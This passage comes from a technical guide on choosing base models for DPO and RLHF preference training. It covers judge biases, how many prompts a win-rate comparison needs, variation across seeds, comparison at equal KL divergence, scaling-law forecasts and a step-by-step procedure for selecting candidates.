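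Position bias is easier to deal with, but its size is hard to predict. Soumik measured a bias of at most 0.04, but used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. *BayesJudge* (2026) used real summaries and found 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its choice when the order changed. In 794 of them, it chose whichever summary came second. Xu and colleagues found almost no position bias in the same model on factual answers. It is safest to run every comparison in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie, although this did not reduce the bias towards elaboration in Xu and colleagues' tests.

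Disagreement between two judges is a useful warning, although they can also agree for the wrong reasons. Mahadik and colleagues had two judges from different companies rank nine DPO settings at each model size. The rank correlation between the judges was 0.90 to 0.98 for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose answers may have been too similar in quality to rank. A trial model can therefore be too small to show which settings work better.

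Human judgement is the standard for all these measures, but annotators often disagree, and few developers can afford them for every trial. At $0.50 to $1 per comparison, judging 500 answers from each of 30 candidates at five sample sizes would cost $37,500 to $75,000. It makes more sense to have people label a few hundred pairs and use those labels to check the model judge.

### How many prompts a win rate needs

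A win rate gives at most one bit of information per prompt, so it is much noisier than a loss averaged over every token. With n prompts and a true win rate p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 500, that is 2.2 percentage points. If a developer tests two models on separate sets of n prompts, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is √(0.5/n), or 3.2 points. Reducing this to 1 point takes 5,000 prompts for each model.

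Using the same prompts for both models reduces the noise, because some prompts are easy or hard for every model. Suppose that model A beats a fixed opponent on 280 of 500 prompts and model B on 250. Treated as separate tests, the difference is 6 points with a standard error of 3.2, which could well be chance. But suppose also that both models had the same result on 400 prompts, only A won on 65 and only B won on 35. If the models were equally good, those last 100 prompts should divide about evenly, and a split as uneven as 65 to 35 would happen only about once in 300 times. Soumik used this method, called McNemar's test, with 400 prompts and could detect differences of about 4 to 5 points.

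When two models' results differ on 20% of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.2/n) for n shared prompts, so using 2,000 prompts reduces it to about 1 percentage point.

### Repeated seeds

More prompts can't reduce the variation between training runs. The random seed determines things like the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in seed can produce different policies. When Kruzhilov repeated a DPO run with eight seeds, the win rates had a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

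If the standard deviation between seeds is 2.5 points and the sampling error from 5,000 prompts is 0.7 points, testing one run on all 5,000 prompts gives a total error of √(2.5² + 0.7²) = 2.6 points. Testing five runs, each on a different 1,000 prompts, takes the same number of judgements and reduces the error to √(2.5²/5 + 0.7²) = 1.3 points. Small runs take little compute to repeat, so repeating them is usually a better use of a trial budget than testing one run on more prompts. For the smallest trials, each repeat should also use a new sample of preference pairs, because the choice of a few hundred pairs may matter more than the seed.

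The developer can also pair seeds, by training both candidates with the same seeds and data samples and analysing the difference within each pair of runs. Kruzhilov did this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. The test needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 5% threshold, because with five pairs the probability that one candidate wins them all by chance is 2/2⁵, or 6.25%. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the candidates are equal.

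### Comparing runs at equal KL divergence

Training on more preference pairs usually also moves the model further from the reference model, so a higher win rate may come from the extra data or the extra distance. To separate the two, a developer can save checkpoints throughout each run, plot win rate against KL divergence, and compare the runs at equal divergence.

The checkpoints must start early. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs, the policy with β = 0.01 had reached a KL divergence of 0.47 per token after half an epoch, while the one with β = 0.02 never exceeded 0.29 in six epochs. Even with a checkpoint every half epoch, the two curves share no KL value.

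Comparison at equal divergence also disadvantages large datasets, because a reward model or policy trained on more comparisons can usefully move further. It is therefore worth comparing each run's best checkpoint as well. The developer should choose that checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure its win rate on another. If the same prompts were used for both, the best of five equally good checkpoints, each tested on its own 500 prompts, would appear to have a win rate about 2.6 percentage points higher than its true one.

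Some papers report KL divergence per token and others per answer, and 0.8 per token is about 160 for an answer of 200 tokens. When the policy is close to the reference model, sampling noise can be larger than the divergence itself. One of Kruzhilov's estimates was −0.003, although a true KL divergence can't be negative. Adding π_ref/π − 1 to the log-ratio of each sampled token prevents negative estimates, because no token can then contribute a negative amount. The added term averages zero under the policy, so the expected estimate doesn't change.

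### What to log in each trial run

- The starting model, the number of preference pairs and prompts, β, the learning rate, the number of steps, the LoRA rank and the random seed.
- For DPO, the held-out loss, together with the average log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers separately, which reveal likelihood displacement.
- For RLHF, the reward model's accuracy and loss on held-out pairs, and its accuracy on a few hundred labelled pairs of the policy's own answers.
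- The average score from the reward model used in training and from one that no run trains against.
- The KL divergence at every checkpoint, with its unit and the number of sampled answers.
- The win rate against one fixed opponent on a fixed set of prompts, in both orders, with the verdict on every prompt saved for paired tests.
- The average length of the answers and the share that use markdown, so that a rising win rate can be checked against changes in style.
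- The judge's exact version and instructions, and its agreement with people on a sample of the same answers.
- Scores on a few skills that the preference data don't cover, such as mathematics in a chat project.

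## Predicting which model will be best after preference training

There appears to be no published test of the rectified law or of Accept then Stop under RLHF or DPO. Lin and colleagues left the question open in 2024, and also wondered whether the flat early phase would appear outside standard fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues built on the law a year later, but again worked only with supervised fine-tuning. Developers choosing a base model for preference training therefore have to rely on indirect evidence.

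Most of that evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually in mathematics. A program checks the final answer, so over-optimisation is much less of a problem than with a learned reward model. Forecasts that work in this setting may fail in RLHF, where a longer run can make the answers worse.

### Scores after SFT

Developers of reasoning models usually run SFT before reinforcement learning, and many assume that the model with the best score after SFT will also be the best after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this assumption on hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied the SFT data and the number of epochs, trained the resulting models with GRPO, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

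A higher SFT score often did not lead to a better result after reinforcement learning. Training for eight epochs on the same SFT data gave a better score after SFT than training for two, but a worse one after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score quickly, but led to a lower final result than training on a random selection. Across one set of Llama-3-8B models, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy.

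A better predictor was pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. To estimate pass@k, one samples n answers to a problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. A model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6% on that problem and a pass@64 of 69%. The measure is useful because GRPO learns from a prompt only if at least one sampled answer is correct. Imagine one model that always solves half the problems and never the rest, and another that solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has the higher pass@1 (50% against 30%), but the second has far more correct answers for training to reinforce.

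Loss on held-out SFT examples also predicted final accuracy well when the models had trained on the same kind of data. The table gives rank correlations with final accuracy.

| What differed between the SFT runs | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
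| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

The result for held-out loss is encouraging for Lin and colleagues' method, which forecasts that quantity. It also casts some doubt on Ouyang and colleagues' decision to give InstructGPT 16 epochs of SFT despite the worse held-out loss. They relied on reward-model scores and human ratings from before reinforcement learning, and Kang and colleagues found that scores at that stage can mislead. But InstructGPT was trained on general instructions with a learned reward model, so the mathematics results may not apply.

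More importantly for model selection, each correlation in the table covers only SFT variants of a single base model. Different base models can respond very differently to the same training. As the number of SFT examples grew, Mistral's accuracy rose both after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B's SFT scores also rose substantially, but its final accuracy hardly changed. A higher SFT score can therefore mean much higher final accuracy for one base model and little or no gain for another. Kang and colleagues list DPO among the methods they did not test.

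### Solutions the model can already find

A small experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) includes different base models. The task uses strings of five digits and two operations, one that rotates the string by one place and one that adds three to the first digit (9 becomes 2). Each problem asks for a sequence of two to four operations that includes both kinds. Qu taught three small models one or both operations, in some cases added examples of combined operations, and then trained the models with GRPO. Each entry gives pass@64 before reinforcement learning, followed by pass@1 after.

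| SFT examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, plus 300 combined | 3% → 17% | 2% → 23% | 9% → 40% |
| Both operations, none combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combined | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combined | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

In the second row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly on its own but solved none of the 150 test problems. Two of them learned nothing from GRPO because they never received a reward. Gemma improved because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. A pass@64 of zero on a small test set is therefore a warning but not a reason to drop a candidate.

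Wherever pass@64 was above zero, it ranked the three base models correctly within each row, except for Qwen3 and Gemma in the first row, where the values were 3% and 2%. Pass@1 before training gives the same ranking, so this experiment doesn't show that pass@64 is the better predictor across base models. The task is artificial and the models are tiny by current standards, but the experiment is a small, direct example of using a low-compute measurement to predict how different base models will rank after reinforcement learning.

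Pass@64 is less informative for preference training. Offline DPO can learn from good answers written by people or other models, even if the policy could not produce them itself. In RLHF, the reward model scores some bad answers higher than others, so the policy still gets some guidance when none of its answers is good. Open-ended tasks also have no program to decide which answers pass. A developer could instead have a trusted judge score 64 answers and use the highest score, but nobody seems to have tested whether this predicts the results of preference training. Taking the highest score also tends to favour answers that the judge overrates.

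### Pre-training loss and compute

Some of a model's potential is already visible in its pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could afford to train many models from scratch. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and used GRPO to train them on puzzles with known solutions. Over the range they could afford, the pass rate R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation C spent on reinforcement learning:

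R = R_ref + b × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a chosen reference amount C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Models with a lower pre-training loss had a higher R_ref, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.93 at 10^16 operations and 0.99 at 10^20. The slope b grew with the number of pre-training tokens and, to a lesser extent, with model size. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model.

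If one model has a lower pre-training loss and more pre-training tokens than another, it should start ahead and extend its lead, so a short trial would rank the two correctly. The ranking is less certain when a small model trained on many tokens has the same pre-training loss as a larger one trained on fewer. The formula then gives them different slopes, and the better choice depends on how long the reinforcement learning lasts.

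A developer can rarely use this relationship to choose between openly available models. The chess models shared one vocabulary and one kind of training data, and the mathematics checkpoints came from a single pre-training run. To compare model families with different vocabularies, a developer would have to use loss per character instead, which would still not account for differences in their training data.

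Pre-training compute is easier to compare across model families. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected benchmark scores for about 7,000 models, most of which other developers had fine-tuned by a mixture of methods. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the 98th percentile of accuracy among the fine-tuned models. This upper limit rose steadily with compute, whereas larger base models often scored lower than smaller ones before fine-tuning. Base models were close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions. Base models' scores are therefore least informative on the kinds of task for which developers most often use preference training.

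The 98th percentile describes the most successful of many attempts, so most single runs will fall short of it. The limit for mathematics also rose from one generation of models to the next, so an older model with the same pre-training compute may have less potential. Pre-training compute can help in drawing up a shortlist, but not in choosing between two recent models of similar size.

### Extending the curve of a reinforcement-learning run

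Another approach is to start the reinforcement learning and extrapolate from its first part. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the early part of a run closely matched the final result after 100,000 GPU hours. Different training methods had different ceilings, while common adjustments, such as changing the order of the training problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

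The curve turns out to be the rectified law in other symbols. Rewriting it for the failure rate gives

1 − R = (A − R₀) × C_mid^B/(C_mid^B + C^B) + (1 − A)

This has the form B/(D_l + D^β) + E, with compute in place of the number of examples. The floor E is 1 − A, and C_mid^B corresponds to the pre-learned data size D_l. So the shape that Lin and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning also describes at least some reinforcement-learning runs. But many curves that start from a finite value and level off have this shape, so the match is weaker evidence than it may seem. The sigmoid also follows a single run as it continues, while Lin and colleagues' curve connects the end points of separate runs on different amounts of data.

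Short runs can't determine the limit in either formula. In two invented runs, both models start with a pass rate of 20% and B is 1. The first run has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU hours, and the second has a ceiling of 80% and a C_mid of 1,500 GPU hours.

| GPU hours | Pass rate with a ceiling of 60% | Pass rate with a ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 300 | 29.2% | 30.0% |
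| 1,000 | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 72.2% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 79.1% |

After 300 hours, the difference is less than one percentage point, too small to detect on a test of 500 problems. Shen and colleagues had this problem in their chess experiments. They could estimate a ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter model, because its runs were the only ones long enough, so they used the straight-line formula for the rest.

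Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used a power law instead. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N), where k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of test problems that the model fails, X is either compute or the number of training examples, and N is the model's size. If k is 0.1, for example, a tenfold increase in X reduces failures by 21%. Larger models have a larger k, but the advantage levels off as models grow. A fit to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and a fit to the early steps of a training run predicted the rest of it. Tan and colleagues then found that the same formula, with new constants, fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

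For fixed N, this is a straight line on logarithmic axes, the kind of line that Accept then Stop extends. The method might therefore work for reinforcement learning with the failure rate in place of the loss. However, Tan and colleagues did not try to select among unrelated models. Within the Qwen family, the largest model was best at every amount of data, so choosing was easy. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because it could take more training steps. Size is less useful for comparing models from different families. The largest Llama reached about 50% on the held-out problems and the largest Qwen about 59%, a difference that a fit to one family could not have predicted.

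The three formulas also give different predictions for very long runs. The power law predicts that failures eventually disappear, the straight line predicts pass rates above 100%, and the sigmoid levels off below its ceiling. Each fits well over its tested range, so a good fit does not justify extrapolating far beyond that range.

The choice of performance measure also affects whether results can be extrapolated. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and could extrapolate their Elo ratings, but could not reliably extrapolate their average scores. They calculated the ratings by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to records of which agent scored higher in each game. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 to 241 points, enough for the better agent to win about 80% of the time. The agents were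 small networks, not language models, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law. Still, the result suggests converting win rates to log-odds before fitting a curve, since a percentage has to flatten as it nears 100%.

### Learned judges and the time of stopping

All of these formulas rise steadily. But with a learned reward, performance can rise and then fall, and two candidates may peak at different times. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports this in creative writing. Its judges were generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdicts as text. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The judges compared pairs of stories that Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had just written, and the policies learned from the verdicts through online DPO. A separate 32-billion-parameter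 judge supplied the gold ratings.

With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The largest policy had the highest peak, but comparing all four at the last step would favour the smaller ones, because the larger ones had already declined. Stopping every run at step 130 would instead favour the largest policy. This may be because larger policies exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

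The pattern did not appear with judges that gave only a verdict. With those judges, larger policies stayed better throughout, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked about 250 Elo points above the 4-billion one. With the reasoning judge, the lead at the peak was only about 80 points. The choice of judge therefore affects how much better one candidate looks than another, as well as when to stop.

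Training with a more accurate judge did not necessarily produce a better policy. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on human-written stories, but policies trained with verdict-only judges reached the higher peak score in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family and may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. When a different judge compared the best stories from two of these pairs, the verdict-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons. This uncertainty is another reason for people to check a sample of the answers before choosing a model.

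### DPO settings do not carry over

A comparison between base models is fair only if each one is trained with suitable settings, and DPO is sensitive to its learning rate and β. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the best and worst settings produced versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that were 295 Elo points apart, so the better version should win about 84% of comparisons with the worse one. DPO's gain over SFT was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT version. Poor settings can therefore lower a model's score by more than the difference between two candidates.

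Finding good settings on a small model and reusing them on a large one would save a lot of computation. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine settings at each model size by their results on chat benchmarks. The rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.70, and those at 4, 8 and 14 billion had correlations with each other of 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between one of the two smaller sizes and one of the three larger sizes was negative. Judged on all benchmarks together, the best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst available choice at 4 billion.

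Settings did not carry over reliably between datasets either. The settings that worked best on Dolci, a set of preference pairs, were also best on UltraFeedback for the smallest model, but were the worst of the nine for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Chance may explain some of these reversals, because each setting had only one training run. Even so, a developer should not give every candidate model the same published settings.

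The early part of a run on the actual model was more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with their final ranking, and the correlation was lowest for the largest model. These are rankings of settings for one model, not of different base models, but the correlations are among the few measurements of how well early DPO results predict later ones. Accept then Stop gave useful rankings in supervised fine-tuning with a far smaller fraction, 1/512 of the data.

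### A forecast that ends in a tie

Suppose a developer plans to train on 64,000 preference pairs and has two candidate models. The developer finds good settings for each, trains each on 1,000 and on 8,000 pairs, and compares every trained model with the same opponent. The gain is the trained model's log-odds of beating that opponent.

| Preference pairs | Gain of model A | Gain of model B |
|---|---|---|
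| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Model A is ahead, but B is improving faster. To extend the two curves, the developer might use the formula a + b√log M, which Aouad and colleagues fitted to the gains from growing numbers of comparisons M. At the three sizes, √log M is 2.63, 3.00 and 3.33. The second increase is 0.89 times the first, so each model should gain another 0.89 times what it gained between 1,000 and 8,000 pairs. This gives 0.60 + 0.89 × 0.10 = 0.69 for A and 0.55 + 0.89 × 0.15 = 0.68 for B.

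Each forecast equals 1.89 times the second measurement minus 0.89 times the first, so extrapolation magnifies the measurement errors. If every measurement has a standard error of 0.02, the standard error of each forecast is 0.02 × √(1.89² + 0.89²), or 0.042, and that of the difference between the two forecasts is 0.059. The predicted difference is less than 0.01, so the models are effectively tied, with only about a 54% chance that A is better.

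An error of 0.02 is also optimistic, because achieving it at a win rate of about 62% takes more than 10,000 prompts, even if different random seeds would give the same result. With 500 prompts, the error is about 0.09 per measurement and 0.27 for the difference between the forecasts, which is roughly six percentage points of win rate. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the error in the difference somewhat.

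The choice of formula matters too:

| Assumption | Model A at 64,000 | Model B at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No gain after 8,000 pairs | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| a + b√log M | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| a + b log M | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| a + b√M | 0.88 | 0.97 |

B catches up only if the next eightfold increase in data improves it at least as much as the last one did. If improvement follows log M, the gain will be the same, but if it follows √log M, the gain will be slightly smaller. The two formulas fit Aouad and colleagues' data almost equally well.

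Neither formula has been tested for comparing base models. Aouad and colleagues used answers from a single model and trained no policy, so their experiment can't show whether two base models follow curves of the same form under PPO or DPO. One might level off early or get worse after its peak.

### A cautious procedure

Given these uncertainties, small trials are better for eliminating weak candidates than for naming a winner. For a planned run on 64,000 pairs, a developer could proceed as follows:

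1. Choose three or four recent models that fit in memory, including the largest from each promising family.
2. Run SFT on all of them with the same data, and avoid many repeated epochs. If a program can check the answers, measure pass@64 as well as pass@1, and drop a candidate only if it is clearly behind on both.
3. Draw nested random samples of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 preference pairs. Train each candidate on each sample with at least three combinations of learning rate and β, then repeat the best combination with two new seeds. For the repeats, draw new samples of 500 and 2,000 from the same 8,000 pairs, so that no extra labels are needed.
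4. Save checkpoints throughout. Pick each run's best checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure it on another, against the same opponent for every candidate.
5. Use the results at 500 and 2,000 pairs to forecast those at 8,000. If the forecasts miss by much more than the measurement error, do not extrapolate further, and rank the candidates by their results at 8,000.
6. If the forecasts hold up, extend the curves to 64,000 with both √log M and log M. Keep every candidate that is within two standard errors of the leader under either formula.
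7. Start the full run with the best two of the remaining candidates, stop both after about 30%, and continue with the better one. If they are still tied, take the one that costs less to run.

With four candidates of similar size, the trials in step 3 process 210,000 pairs, about 3.3 times as many as a full run. The winner's full run and the runner-up's partial run bring the total to about 4.6 full runs. Training all four candidates on the whole dataset with three settings each would take 12 full runs. The saving is much smaller than in supervised fine-tuning because each candidate needs its own settings and repeated runs.

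The larger saving may be in labels. The trials need only 8,000 comparisons, and at $0.50 to $1 each, the other 56,000 would cost $28,000 to $56,000. A developer who chooses the model first can collect the remaining comparisons on that model's own answers, which are usually better for training it than another model's answers. But the full run would then use different data from the trials, so the forecast for 64,000 pairs would no longer strictly apply.
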